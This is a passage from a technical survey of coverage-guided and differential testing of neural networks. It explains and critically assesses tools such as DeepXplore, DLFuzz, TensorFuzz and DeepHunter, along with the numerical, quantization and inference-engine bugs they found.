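| Dataset | Differences found for each of the three networks | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073, 1,968 and 827 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
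| Photographs | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Road frames | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| PDF malware | 1,103, 789 and 1,253 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Android malware | 2,000, 2,000 and 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | none |

DeepXplore moves on from a seed as soon as it finds one difference, so one pass over the 2,000 seeds can find at most 2,000 differences. All three Android networks reached that maximum. Even the lowest count, 789, means about two seeds in five led to a disagreement.

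These numbers are closer to a best case than to a typical result, because Pei and colleagues chose the settings by trial to maximise the rate of differences and the coverage. They don't report how many of the differences a person would call errors, and they warn that a large count can come from many versions of one underlying fault. For the photographs, brightness changes alone gave a rate close to 100%, but some of the pictures may have become very dark or bright, since the lighting rule keeps pixel values within their normal range without limiting the total change.

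Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore generated at least one difference-inducing input per second, on average, on a laptop with a GTX 1070 graphics card. Their timing tables support this for three of the five datasets. The first difference took 0.17 to 0.65 seconds for digits, about half a second for road frames and at most a quarter of a second for PDF files. It took just over a second for photographs with the best settings and 5.8 to 7.65 seconds for Android apps. Pei and colleagues note that the first difference from a seed is the hardest to find, so later ones may come faster.

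The search uses little compute because it doesn't train any networks. Predicting the class of one image with VGG-16 and computing the gradients takes about 120 milliseconds on a GTX 1080 Ti, while training that network on the same card can take seven days.

The best step size differs between datasets. For photographs, finding the first input on which the models disagreed took 9.3 seconds at a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds at 10 and 6.66 seconds at 100. This pattern is consistent with small steps making slow progress and large ones overshooting. For road frames, the time stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds across the whole range. A ten-thousandfold change in step size should affect a search of many steps, so those searches probably ended after very few steps, or fixed overheads took up most of the time.

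Raising the weight on coverage from 0.5 to 3 slowed the search on all five datasets, from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files and from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds for photographs. Pei and colleagues conclude that 0.5 tends to be the best weight, but they timed no lower weight.

DeepXplore's inputs activated on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test images and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial examples. DeepXplore took between 6.6 seconds for the smallest digit network and 196.4 seconds for one of the Android networks to reach 100% coverage, using 6 to 35 seeds. For the image and driving networks, however, the 100% figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there are very hard to activate.

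### When the models are nearly the same

Differential testing works only if the networks differ, and Pei and colleagues measured how much they need to differ. They trained LeNet-1, the smallest digit network, on 60,000 images for ten epochs (complete passes through the training data). They then trained variants with a different number of training images, epochs or filters (small sets of weights that each produce one channel). For each variant, they recorded the average number of steps, over 100 seeds, that DeepXplore needed to find an input on which the variant and the original disagreed, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

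| Difference from the original network | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | timed out |
| 1 training image | timed out |
| 100 training images | 616.1 |
| 1,000 training images | 503.7 |
| 10,000 training images | 256.9 |
| 5 epochs | 453.8 |
| 10 epochs | 433.9 |
| 20 epochs | 348.7 |
| 40 epochs | 210 |
| 1 filter per layer | 69.6 |
| 2 filters per layer | 53.9 |
| 3 filters per layer | 33.1 |
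| 4 filters per layer | 18.7 |

The formula for the score explains the timeouts. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the setting for the digit networks, the terms for two identical networks cancel on every input, so gradient ascent can only increase the coverage term. If the networks are nearly identical, the difference between their terms has a very small gradient, and the inputs on which they disagree are also rare.

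A variation on the hand-worked search shows both effects. Suppose the two networks take the same number $x$ as input, and the first outputs $\sigma(x)$ while the second outputs $\sigma(x - 0.1)$. They disagree only when $x$ lies between 0 and 0.1. If the search starts from $x = 2$ with the same settings as before and DeepXplore picks the second network, the first step moves $x$ by only 0.016, and the search needs about 180 steps to reach this interval. If DeepXplore picks the first network instead, the score improves as $x$ moves away from the interval, and the search never reaches it.

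The filter results are much better than the others, probably because adding a filter forces the two networks to start from different weights. Networks that start from different random weights end up different even if they learn from the same data. The pair with no difference timed out on every seed, which could happen only if both copies started from the same weights. This suggests that the pairs in the data and epoch experiments also shared starting weights. If so, the slow rows apply mainly to a developer comparing a network with a lightly altered copy of itself, and separately trained networks should be far easier to tell apart. Pei and colleagues count the single-image case as the only real failure.

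### DLFuzz compares a model with itself

DeepXplore requires at least two networks. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one, because it compares the network's answers before and after a tiny change to the image. It relies on the metamorphic relation behind adversarial examples, that such a change shouldn't alter the answer, so any change of answer counts as an error.

DLFuzz maximises

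$$obj(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(x) - c(x) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the network's confidence in its current answer, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are its confidences in the next $k$ most likely classes, and $n_1$ to $n_m$ are the outputs of $m$ selected neurons. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10.

Suppose a digit classifier gives 0.60 to its answer, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 to the next four classes, and 0.02 in total to the other five. The first part of the score is 0.38 − 0.60 = −0.22. Because the probabilities add up to one, the next four classes can gain at most 0.02 unless the probability of the current answer falls, so in practice the search mostly lowers $c$.

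For each image, DLFuzz keeps a list of seeds that starts with only that image. It takes the first seed off the list, selects ten neurons, computes the gradient once and applies it up to three times. After each application, DLFuzz adds the mutant to the list as a new seed if it has raised neuron coverage by enough and lies within a distance of 0.02 from the original image. The required rise shrinks as the run goes on, because new coverage becomes harder to find. If the network's answer has changed, DLFuzz saves the mutant as an adversarial input and goes on to the next seed. One image can therefore produce many adversarial inputs, whereas DeepXplore stops at the first.

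Guo and colleagues offer four strategies, which choose the neurons that past tests activated most often, those they activated least often, those with the largest weights, or those closest to the activation threshold. The first two are based on a rule of thumb in software testing that code which runs very often or very rarely is more likely to contain defects. All four strategies raised coverage more than DeepXplore did and performed about equally well. The first did slightly better and became the default. Choosing neurons that already fire often can increase coverage because they are more likely to have a nonzero gradient to follow, and pushing them may also change other neurons.

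### How DLFuzz compares with DeepXplore

Guo and colleagues ran both tools on the digit and photograph classifiers that Pei and colleagues had used, with 20 random images for each network. Averaged over the six networks, DLFuzz produced 338.59% more adversarial inputs, with 89.82% smaller perturbations and 2.86% higher neuron coverage, and took 20.11% less time per adversarial input. Guo and colleagues also inspected all 366 adversarial inputs from DLFuzz and found none in which the object had visibly become something else, which supports the assumption that the answer should not have changed.

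The 338.59% gain is less impressive than it sounds. The smallest gain, 135%, comes from 47 adversarial inputs for DLFuzz against 20 for DeepXplore, and the largest, 584.62%, from 89 against 13. DeepXplore saves at most one input per seed on each pass, so 20 from 20 images is its maximum, while DLFuzz can count several variants of the same image. The comparison of perturbation sizes also favours DLFuzz, because DeepXplore makes visible changes on purpose.

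DLFuzz's time saving over DeepXplore varies a lot between networks. DLFuzz needed 3.45 seconds per adversarial input on VGG-16 and 3.66 on VGG-19, while DeepXplore, which runs all three photograph classifiers together, needed 10.47. On ResNet50, DLFuzz needed 16.70 seconds, 59.42% more than DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to choose among the network's 94,056 neurons. ResNet50 has by far the most neurons of the six networks, so the time spent choosing them could be a serious problem for larger networks.

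Lee and colleagues later compared the tools' ways of choosing neurons by putting each one into the same algorithm. They ran 20 images for ten minutes each on every digit network and 10 images for an hour each on every photograph network, and kept the changes to an average distance of 0.05. The algorithm follows only the gradient of the selected neurons and omits the terms that lower the network's confidence in its answer, so they compared neuron selection, not the complete tools. They ran DeepXplore on one network with labelled images. The table counts distinct pairs of an image and a wrong label from the runs that aimed at neuron coverage.

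| Network | Random neurons | DeepXplore's choice | DLFuzz's default | DLFuzz, rotating three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 38 | 26 | 3 | 33 |
| LeNet-5 | 39 | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| VGG-19 | 56 | 25 | 9 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

DeepXplore's strategy of picking a random neuron among those not yet activated never beat picking at random from all neurons. DLFuzz's default did worst on every network, although it often produced many adversarial inputs. On VGG-19 it made an average of 4,713 per image, four times as many as random selection. Lee and colleagues explain that the most active neurons stay the same as testing goes on, so the search keeps producing near copies. Such copies may have inflated DLFuzz's lead in the original comparison, which counted adversarial inputs without checking how much they differed. Rotating the strategies worked much better, and Lee and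 colleagues' own tool, which learns its strategy during the run, found the most wrong labels on all four networks.

### How far DLFuzz differs from an ordinary attack

An ordinary adversarial attack starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and follows the gradient that makes the right answer less likely, while keeping the change too small to see. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard example, takes many small steps and moves the image back to the limit whenever it goes beyond a fixed distance from the original. Without its neuron term and seed list, DLFuzz would be an attack of this kind, with a slightly unusual score and only three steps along each gradient. Guo and colleagues say they took the method of optimising the input from gradient-based attacks.

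DLFuzz is also less strict than PGD about distance. It uses its limit of 0.02 to decide which mutants become new seeds, but a mutant that changes the network's answer counts even if it exceeds the limit. The average distances reported for the digit networks include 0.28 and 0.27, well above 0.02.

DLFuzz adds an attempt to spread the adversarial inputs over more of the network's behaviour, and the value of this depends on whether higher neuron coverage leads to more or different errors. Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz only with DeepXplore, not with an ordinary attack. Other evidence is discouraging. Yang and colleagues recount earlier work in which a coverage-driven method was worse than a gradient-based one both at uncovering defects and at making models more robust. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*,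 found that existing attacks uncovered fewer defects and produced less natural images when a neuron coverage term was added.

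## How does coverage-guided fuzzing work on a neural network?

A coverage-guided fuzzer changes inputs at random, runs the network on them and keeps those that cause new internal behaviour, much as AFL keeps files that reach new code. Unlike DeepXplore and DLFuzz, it does not calculate which way to push an input. Odena and Goodfellow believed that their tool, TensorFuzz, was the first to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks.

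### The TensorFuzz loop

TensorFuzz can test any model written for TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning. The tester supplies a corpus of at least one seed. AFL mutates raw bytes, but TensorFuzz allows only inputs that the network could plausibly receive. Images must have the right size and pixel range, and text may contain only characters from the training vocabulary. The fuzzer then repeats five steps:

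1. The input chooser picks an element of the corpus.
2. The mutator changes it at random.
3. The network runs on the mutant and returns its activations, along with any other values needed to recognise a failure.
4. The objective function checks those other values. It might look for an invalid number, or for a difference between the answers of two versions of a model. If it finds one, TensorFuzz saves the mutant as a test case.
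5. The coverage analyser compares the activations with those it has stored. If they are new, the mutant joins the corpus.

TensorFuzz mutates and runs many inputs at once, because graphics cards work in parallel.

The input chooser favours recent additions. At time $t$, it picks element $c_k$, which joined the corpus at time $t_k$, with probability

$$p(c_k, t) = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}$$

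If three elements joined the corpus at times 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%. An element that joined ten time units before another is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so the choice of time unit strongly affects selection. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that recent additions are more likely to lead to new coverage. They found that picking uniformly at random also worked acceptably, but their formula was faster.

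For images, the mutator adds white noise, which changes each pixel by a separate random amount. The tester can limit how far any pixel moves from its value in the original seed, so that the mutant probably still belongs to the same class. For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or replaces one random character, so "cat" might become "ct", "caqt" or "cab".

In the 2019 version of the work, Odena and Goodfellow, joined by Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, combined the fuzzer with property-based testing. In this kind of testing, a programmer states a property that a function should always satisfy, and the system generates tests of it.

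### When an activation vector counts as new

The coverage analyser stores a list of activations, or activation vector, for each element of the corpus. It keeps a mutant only if its vector lies farther than a distance $L$ from every stored one:

$$\min_{c \in C} \lVert a(x) - a(c) \rVert > L$$

Here $C$ is the corpus, $a(x)$ is the activation vector of input $x$, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, $L$ is 1, and the corpus holds one element with the vector (0, 0). Three mutants arrive in turn:

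| Mutant's vector | Nearest stored vector | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.71 | dropped |
| (1.2, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.20 | kept |
| (2.0, 0.3) | (1.2, 0) | 0.85 | dropped |

The order matters. If (2.0, 0.3) had arrived before (1.2, 0), the analyser would have kept it and dropped (1.2, 0).

With a threshold of 0, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would have kept the first mutant instead of the second, because the first activates both neurons. Coverage would then be 100%, and the fuzzer would drop every later mutant. Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that is harder to exhaust, so that continued fuzzing keeps making progress. The distance rule easily meets this requirement. In a square with sides of length 10, a grid with a spacing of 1.1 has room for 100 vectors. With ten activations instead of two, a grid with the same spacing has room for 10 billion.

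They also wanted a measure that takes little compute and works on any architecture. Neuron coverage is designed for ReLU networks. The sign-based criteria of Sun and colleagues require a network arranged in layers, and don't obviously extend to attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens, or to residual connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. The distance rule needs only a list of numbers, so it doesn't depend on the architecture.

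However, the tester has to choose $L$ and which activations to store. The analyser would have kept all three mutants with $L$ at 0.1 and none with $L$ at 3. Odena and Goodfellow chose the activations by trial. They often got good results by storing just the logits, which are the output scores before the network turns them into probabilities, or the layer before the logits.

Comparing each mutant with every stored vector becomes slow as the corpus grows, so TensorFuzz uses a library that finds an approximate nearest neighbour. If the library misses the true nearest vector, it returns one that is farther away, so these errors can only add unnecessary inputs to the corpus. Odena and Goodfellow suggest a faster check that sometimes drops new inputs, but they did not test it. Some networks give slightly different activations each time they run on the same input, and TensorFuzz then allows that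 input into the corpus twice.

### What random mutation can do that gradients cannot

Random mutation is useful when a tester can recognise a failure but can't measure how close an input is to causing it. Odena and Goodfellow's main example is NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Gradient ascent needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to its target, but an output of 3.7 is no closer to NaN than an output of 2, so there is no obvious score to use.

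A badly written error calculation can produce NaN, for example if it multiplies a class's probability by the probability's logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero, so a class whose logit is 104 below the highest gets a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity is NaN.

The distance rule could help a fuzzer reach large gaps between logits. A mutant with a gap of 30 has a very different activation vector from one with a gap of 10, so it joins the corpus, and its mutants may reach a gap of 50. TensorFuzz found NaN values in a digit classifier that Odena and Goodfellow had trained with deliberately unsafe arithmetic.

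A tester who suspected this calculation could use gradient ascent to widen the gap directly, so the argument for random mutation is strongest when nobody knows which operation is unsafe. Odena and Goodfellow claim only that gradients might not help.

Text poses a similar problem, because a character can't change by a small amount and a model either writes a forbidden word or doesn't. Odena and Goodfellow tested a small text generator, and for the activation vector they used its internal state after it read the prompt. The generator chooses characters partly at random, so they reset the random seed before each run to make the same prompt always give the same text.

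### How DeepHunter limits changes to an image

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different weakness of random mutation. Small changes rarely cause errors, while large ones often produce meaningless images. TensorFuzz only adds noise, but DeepHunter also changes contrast, brightness and blur, and can shift, scale, shear or rotate an image. It counts an error when the changes alter the network's prediction, so they must not alter what the image shows.

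DeepHunter allows at most one shift, scaling, shear or rotation per image, because repeated ones tend to produce meaningless pictures. It can change pixel values many times, but limits the total change:

$$f(I, I') = \begin{cases} L_\infty \le 255 & \text{if } L_0 < \alpha \times size(I) \\ L_\infty < \beta \times 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, and the tester sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.2. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if at most 15 of them change, they may change by any amount. If more than 15 change, each must change by less than 51 out of 255.

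DeepHunter measures the change from a reference image, not from the previous mutant, so small changes can't add up without limit. If it brightens a digit by 30 twice, the total of 60 exceeds the limit, so it rejects the second change. The reference is normally the seed, but a slight rotation moves nearly every pixel, so after a rotation DeepHunter uses the rotated seed instead. The printed algorithm compares the rotated image with the old reference before replacing it, which would reject most rotations, so the program presumably replaces the reference first.

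The limit only roughly indicates whether a changed image keeps its meaning. Changing fifteen freely chosen pixels might close the gaps in a 3 and make it look like an 8, although blur and contrast changes are unlikely to do that.

### Batches and seed selection in DeepHunter

DeepHunter's corpus consists of batches of images instead of single images. The fuzzer picks a batch, samples some of its images and decides how many mutants to make from each. It makes more from images with more room left to change, which it estimates as

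$$\beta \times 255 \times size(I) - \sum |I - I'_0|$$

where $I'_0$ is the reference image. With $\beta$ at 0.2, an unchanged digit image scores 39,984. After every pixel has become brighter by 30, it scores 16,464.

The fuzzer sets aside mutants that cause an error and does not mutate them again. The rest form a new batch, which the fuzzer adds to the corpus if the batch as a whole increases coverage. A mutant that adds no coverage itself therefore still enters the corpus if another image in its batch does add coverage.

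DeepHunter chooses between batches according to how often it has already fuzzed them. The probability of picking batch $B$, which it has fuzzed $f(B)$ times, is

$$P(B) = \max\left(1 - \frac{f(B)}{\gamma},\ p_{min}\right)$$

If $\gamma$ is 10 and $p_{min}$ is 0.2, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch fuzzed four times has 0.6, and a batch fuzzed eight or more times has 0.2. Several new batches can have a probability of 1 at once, so $P(B)$ must be the chance that the fuzzer accepts batch $B$ when considering it, not the batch's share of all picks.

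TensorFuzz's rule soon stops picking old inputs, while this one keeps picking them. Xie, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches inside DeepHunter in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*. On a small digit classifier, picking by frequency found 2,096 errors, picking uniformly found 2,030, and two rules that favour recent inputs found 680 and 677. Avoiding a strong preference for recent inputs mattered much more than counting how often the fuzzer had used each input.

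### How much coverage DeepHunter gained

The tester can choose which coverage criterion decides whether a batch joins the corpus. Xie and colleagues included neuron coverage, four of DeepGauge's five criteria, and bottom-k neuron coverage, which measures the share of neurons that are among the $k$ least active in their layer on at least one test. They also wanted to include a criterion based on MC/DC, but it took too much computation. They mistakenly describe TensorFuzz as relying on basic neuron coverage, when it uses the distance rule.

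The experiments covered seven networks on three datasets: LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-50 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Each run started from 1,000 correctly classified images, or 500 for ImageNet, and lasted 24 hours. The table shows average coverage across the seven networks.

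| Criterion | Seeds only | After fuzzing | Gain on individual networks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 0.8 to 12.8 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 27.7 to 60.8 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 3.1 to 23.2 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 3.0 to 21.8 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 0.1 to 8.8 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 0 to 6.9 |

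Adding images can't lower coverage under these criteria, so some increase was certain. The table compares the fuzzed images only with the seeds, not with an equal number of randomly changed images, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guidance. It does show that boundary coverage is hard to achieve, contrary to Odena and Goodfellow's claim that a few examples exercise all of it.

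A coverage signal can limit what a fuzzer finds, as in the ResNet-20 run guided by neuron coverage. After 24 batches, no mutant activated a new neuron, although coverage was only about 11%. The fuzzer could then only keep making single changes to the images it already had, and it found no errors. With each of the other five criteria, it found more than 6,000 errors on the same network.

### Generated images and edited programs

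In *CAGFuzz*, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) argue that pixel limits like DeepHunter's can't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. They instead make mutants with CycleGAN, a method that trains two neural networks to do opposite jobs, such as turning photographs into Van Gogh-style paintings and back. CAGFuzz splits a dataset in half and trains one network to turn images from the first half into images like those in the second, and the other to do the reverse. Passing an image through both networks gives a slightly altered copy, which is the mutant.

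CAGFuzz then checks that the copy still has the same content by running both images through VGG-19, a photograph classifier, and comparing the vectors from its last layer. It keeps the five most similar mutants, all with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The generators never use the network under test, so the same images can test several networks. CAGFuzz uses TensorFuzz's recency formula to choose which image to mutate.

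Its coverage rule is weaker than standard neuron coverage. Zhang and colleagues count a mutant as new if it activates more neurons than the image it came from, for example 35 out of 100 instead of 32. Earlier tests could already have activated all 35. A mutant that activated only 30 would not count, even if no earlier test had activated any of them.

*CoCoFuzzing*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues, applies the loop to three networks that read program code. One writes a summary of a Java method, and the other two predict its name. CoCoFuzzing uses ten edits that don't change what a program does, such as declaring an unused variable, adding and subtracting the same number, duplicating an assignment, renaming a variable and inserting a branch or loop that never runs. For each program, it tries all ten and keeps the one that activates the most new neurons, then repeats this up to twice more. The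 limit of three edits keeps the amount of added code close to the roughly 28% of irrelevant code that earlier research found in real projects.

The table shows results on 1,000 programs. Higher scores are better. BLEU measures how closely a summary matches a reference text, and F1 measures how well the words in a predicted name match those in the real one. The last column gives the score after the most damaging single edit.

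| Model | Measure | Original programs | Three random edits | CoCoFuzzing | Most damaging single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum | BLEU | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 |
| CODE2SEQ | F1 | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 |
| CODE2VEC | F1 | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 |

CoCoFuzzing lowered the scores more than random edits did, but it also examined up to 30 candidates per program, while the random method made three. On NeuralCodeSum, inserting one branch that never runs lowered the scores slightly more than CoCoFuzzing did. In all three models, the edit that lowered the scores most was a branch or loop that never runs, and these edits also activated the most new neurons. The guidance may therefore work mainly by favouring edits that add a lot of code. Wei and colleagues didn't test the simpler rule of always inserting a branch or loop.

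### Fuzzing many specifications at once

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, mainly try to make the loop faster. Each specification they test gives a permitted range for every pixel around a starting image and requires the network's answer to stay the same within those ranges. Their fuzzer handles all the specifications for a network in parallel and runs every step of the loop on the graphics card. TensorFuzz runs the network on batches but does the mutation and coverage checks in slower Python code.

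On average, half of the mutation steps use gradients, as PGD does, and the rest add random changes. In one version of the fuzzer, the size of each change depends on the pixel's permitted range. With a scale factor of 0.1, a pixel that may vary by 0.2 moves in steps of about 0.02, and one that may vary by 0.05 moves in steps of about 0.005. The other version uses one step size for all pixels, based on the average range.

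Zhang and Sui's fuzzer uses neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.1. It keeps a mutant that activates a new neuron or violates its specification, then picks inputs in proportion to a score that gives 10 points for new coverage and 100 for a violation. None of their experiments turns coverage off, so they don't show whether coverage helped.

The experiments cover six networks and more than 400 specifications. The parallel fuzzer had one minute for all of a network's specifications, while the baseline, which handles one input at a time, had one minute for each specification.

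| Benchmark | Baseline: mutants per second | Parallel: mutants per second | Baseline: violations | Parallel: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 407.3 to 417.9 | 19,229 | 73,316 to 75,208 |
| CIFAR100 | 15.2 | 516.4 to 524.0 | 14,562 | 60,242 to 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 395.1 to 430.7 | 16,890 | 23,125 to 25,274 |

Zhang and Sui report that their parallel fuzzer runs up to 40 times as fast and finds about 4 times as many violations on traffic signs and CIFAR100, but only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet. Both versions of the fuzzer performed similarly, so most of the gain came from running in parallel, not from adjusting the step for each pixel.

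The violation counts are a poor measure of how many different errors the fuzzer found. At 407.3 mutants per second, three one-minute runs on the three traffic-sign networks produce about 73,300 mutants, almost exactly the number of violations, so nearly every mutant counted as a violation. This is presumably because the fuzzer strongly favours inputs that have already violated their specification, and slightly changed versions of these usually violate it again.

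The baseline is also Zhang and Sui's own version of DeepHunter's loop. They say they wrote it because DeepHunter has no official public code, although Xie and colleagues gave a public address for the tool when they described it. The baseline found its first violation just after 60 seconds on all three benchmarks, even though its speed ranged from 11 to 80 mutants per second. Zhang and Sui attribute the delay to the baseline's low speed, but such similar times suggest that the program recorded violations only at the end of each one-minute run.

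On traffic signs, both fuzzers reached 100% neuron coverage, but one found about four times as many violations as the other. Zhang and Sui acknowledge that neuron coverage is a coarse measure that doesn't necessarily track violations, and they attribute the extra violations mainly to that fuzzer's speed.

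## What kinds of bugs did the tools find?

The tools found thousands of failures, some more clearly bugs than others. If a network returns NaN, something is wrong whatever the input was. If it changes its answer when a photograph gets brighter, it has made a mistake only if the photograph still shows the same thing. The fix depends on where the fault is. A programmer can correct faulty code in the software that runs a network, but a bad rule that the network has learned isn't in any line of code, so developers have to retrain the network and hope that the rule changes.

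### Numerical errors

The clearest failures that TensorFuzz found were numerical. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe version of the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how far a classifier's probabilities are from the right label. After 35,000 training steps it got 98% of held-out images right, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error. They ran the fuzzer ten times from random MNIST seeds, and every run found a NaN or infinity. Ten runs of random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none.

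The fault was planted for the experiment, so the result shows that TensorFuzz can find such an error but not how often real code contains one. A classifier doesn't normally compute its loss once it is in use, so this kind of fault is mainly a risk during training, where a single NaN can spread through the gradient to every weight.

The 2019 version of the work moved on to existing faults. Odena and Goodfellow report finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories and using the system to make performance improvements to TensorFlow. The TensorFlow work presumably relied on property-based testing. A programmer who speeds up an operation can specify that the old and new versions must return the same result, then use the fuzzer to search for an input on which they differ.

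The GitHub errors are better evidence than the planted error because nobody introduced them to test the fuzzer. Still, Odena and Goodfellow describe the library as a prototype that they hope people will eventually use on real software.

### Bugs in the software that runs networks

A trained network is essentially a file of weights that other programs load to do the calculations. Ordinary fuzzers can test parts of those programs, and *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017) is a programmer's account of doing so. The programmer concluded that fuzzing belongs in normal software development, but warned that programmers have to write adapters to connect the fuzzer to each function and that the fuzzer won't find every bug. Code coverage can guide the search because many of the functions around a network, such as those that decode files, branch on their input like any other program.

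The part that does the calculations is harder to test because one network uses the same operations on every image. Luo, Chai and colleagues therefore mutate the network instead of the image in *Graph-based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engines* (2020). Their fuzzer joins operations such as convolution, ReLU and addition into new networks, adds or removes connections, and changes the sizes of the data passed between operations. It doesn't need to train these networks.

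Its coverage measure records which operations the generated networks have used, how many inputs and outputs each had, which operations followed which, and what sizes and settings the operations used. In an example with three small networks, all three available operations appear, so operation-type coverage is 100%. Only a third of the possible connections between operations appear, and the overall score is 61.8%.

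Luo and colleagues tested MNN, an inference engine from Alibaba that runs trained networks efficiently on phones and other devices. They found more than 40 different exceptions, including crashes, NaN values and infinities. Some occurred while MNN converted a network into its own format, some occurred while it ran the network, and others were outputs that didn't match the expected ones. The search tried different operations and returned more often to those that had worked well. It found 9.7 more exceptions than choosing operations at random did.

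The expected output came from running the same network in an established framework such as TensorFlow. This is differential testing under unusually good conditions, because both programs have the same weights and should return the same numbers apart from rounding. A large difference is therefore an error in one of the programs, even if the network computes nothing useful or the input is meaningless.

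### Disagreements after compression

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller or faster, is a less clear case. Odena and Goodfellow trained another MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, this time without unsafe arithmetic, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then looked for disagreements near individual images, using only the 32-bit version's activations as coverage and changing no pixel by more than 0.4. It found a disagreement for about 70% of the images they tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

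The size of a 0.4 change depends on the pixel scale, which Odena and Goodfellow don't specify. They say only that the fuzzer keeps pixels within the range of the training images. On the common scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, 0.4 is 102 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easily visible. A white stroke could fade to 0.6 while the black background brightened to 0.4, leaving the digit faint but still visible. On a scale from −1 to 1, the limit would allow half that change, and on the raw scale from 0 to 255 the change would be invisible. Odena and Goodfellow chose the limit because images that close to a seed nearly always have a clear label.

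TensorFuzz describes the disagreements between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a digit classifier as real errors that could have occurred in use. That is fair, but cutting an ordinary-sized number from 32 bits to 16 changes it by at most about 0.1%, so the two versions usually disagree only where the two highest class scores are almost tied. The fuzzer had therefore pushed each digit close to the point where the original network's own answer would change, and the 32-bit version could be the wrong one. The two versions also agreed on all 10,000 ordinary images, which suggests that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar images would cause a disagreement.

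Xie and colleagues ran a larger test with images that DeepHunter had generated. They converted a random 1%, a random 50% or all of a network's weights from 32 to 16 bits and counted the images on which the converted network failed. The seed images caused no failures. The table gives the lowest and highest counts across the six coverage criteria that guided the fuzzer.

| Network | 1% of weights converted | 50% converted | All converted |
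|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 9 to 63 | 43 to 141 | 36 to 164 |
| LeNet-4 | 9 to 39 | 31 to 84 | 25 to 85 |
| LeNet-5 | 2 to 16 | 22 to 91 | 23 to 100 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 62 | 0 to 71 |
| VGG-16 | 1 to 11 | 3 to 48 | 5 to 52 |
| MobileNet | 33 to 89 | 400 to 1,198 | 435 to 1,113 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 to 22 | 11,805 to 58,796 | 11,793 to 58,747 |

Converting all the weights sometimes caused fewer failures than converting half of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in different weights can cancel out.

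The counts come without the number of images tested, so they don't give a failure rate. ResNet-50's counts jump from at most 22 to at least 11,805 once half the weights are converted, while no other network's count passes 1,200. This looks more like one systematic problem in converting ResNet-50 than tens of thousands of separate weaknesses. A developer would still want to know about it, but a handful of the images would have been enough to show it.

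### Misclassified images, and how many are valid

Most of the reported failures are altered images that a network classifies differently from the original. DeepHunter generated between 19,500 and 54,200 of them across its seven networks, depending on the coverage criterion. Not all of them are errors, because altering an image of a 5 can make it unreadable or turn it into a clear 6.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked validity automatically. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the same images as the classifier. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they treated an image as invalid if the network rebuilt it too badly. They set the cut-off at the point that best separated the training images from images in an unrelated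 dataset.

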